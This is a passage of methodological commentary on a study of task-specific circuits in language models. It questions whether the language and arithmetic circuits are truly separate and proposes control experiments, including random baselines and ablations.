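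But the separation is uneven. The three language circuits scored between 0.23 and 0.29 on arithmetic, or 38 to 48% of the arithmetic circuit's score. Kisako and colleagues report no comparison with random connections, so we can't tell whether the language circuits contain something useful for arithmetic or whether any 2.5% of the connections would do as well. Not all the models show this unevenness. In Gemma-2-2B, the three language circuits scored at most 0.09 on arithmetic, compared with 0.41 for the arithmetic circuit.

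Language tasks also differed from one another. In Qwen3-8B, the circuit for categories scored 0.07 and 0.08 on the other two language tasks in the table, hardly better than the arithmetic circuit did. Some of the apparent gap between language and arithmetic may therefore be due to differences that would appear between any two tasks.

In another control, the model had to spell out an expression without calculating it. The circuit for this task scored 0.48 on arithmetic, 80% of the arithmetic circuit's score. Much of the arithmetic score may therefore come from reading the numbers rather than calculating. Kisako and colleagues suggest instead that the spelling circuit included unnecessary connections. When they used the smallest circuit that could do each task well, the spelling circuits transferred less to other tasks.

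The method also tests whether a circuit is sufficient for a task, not whether it is necessary. Suppose the circuits for two tasks have 100 connections each and share 90 of them. If the other ten in each circuit are essential, each circuit will fail on the other task despite the large overlap. Kisako and colleagues measured the overlap directly and found it generally low, but a few shared connections could still matter a great deal. Removing each circuit and testing both skills would show whether they do.

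Han and colleagues did disrupt the chosen parts and found a similar separation between language and formal reasoning, which makes the conclusion more credible. None of the ten tasks Kisako and colleagues studied involved programming. To apply their method to the Coding Spot question, one could keep only the circuit for a program that swaps two words and test it on sums, then do the reverse. Random circuits of the same size would provide the missing baseline, and removing each circuit in turn would test for a double dissociation.
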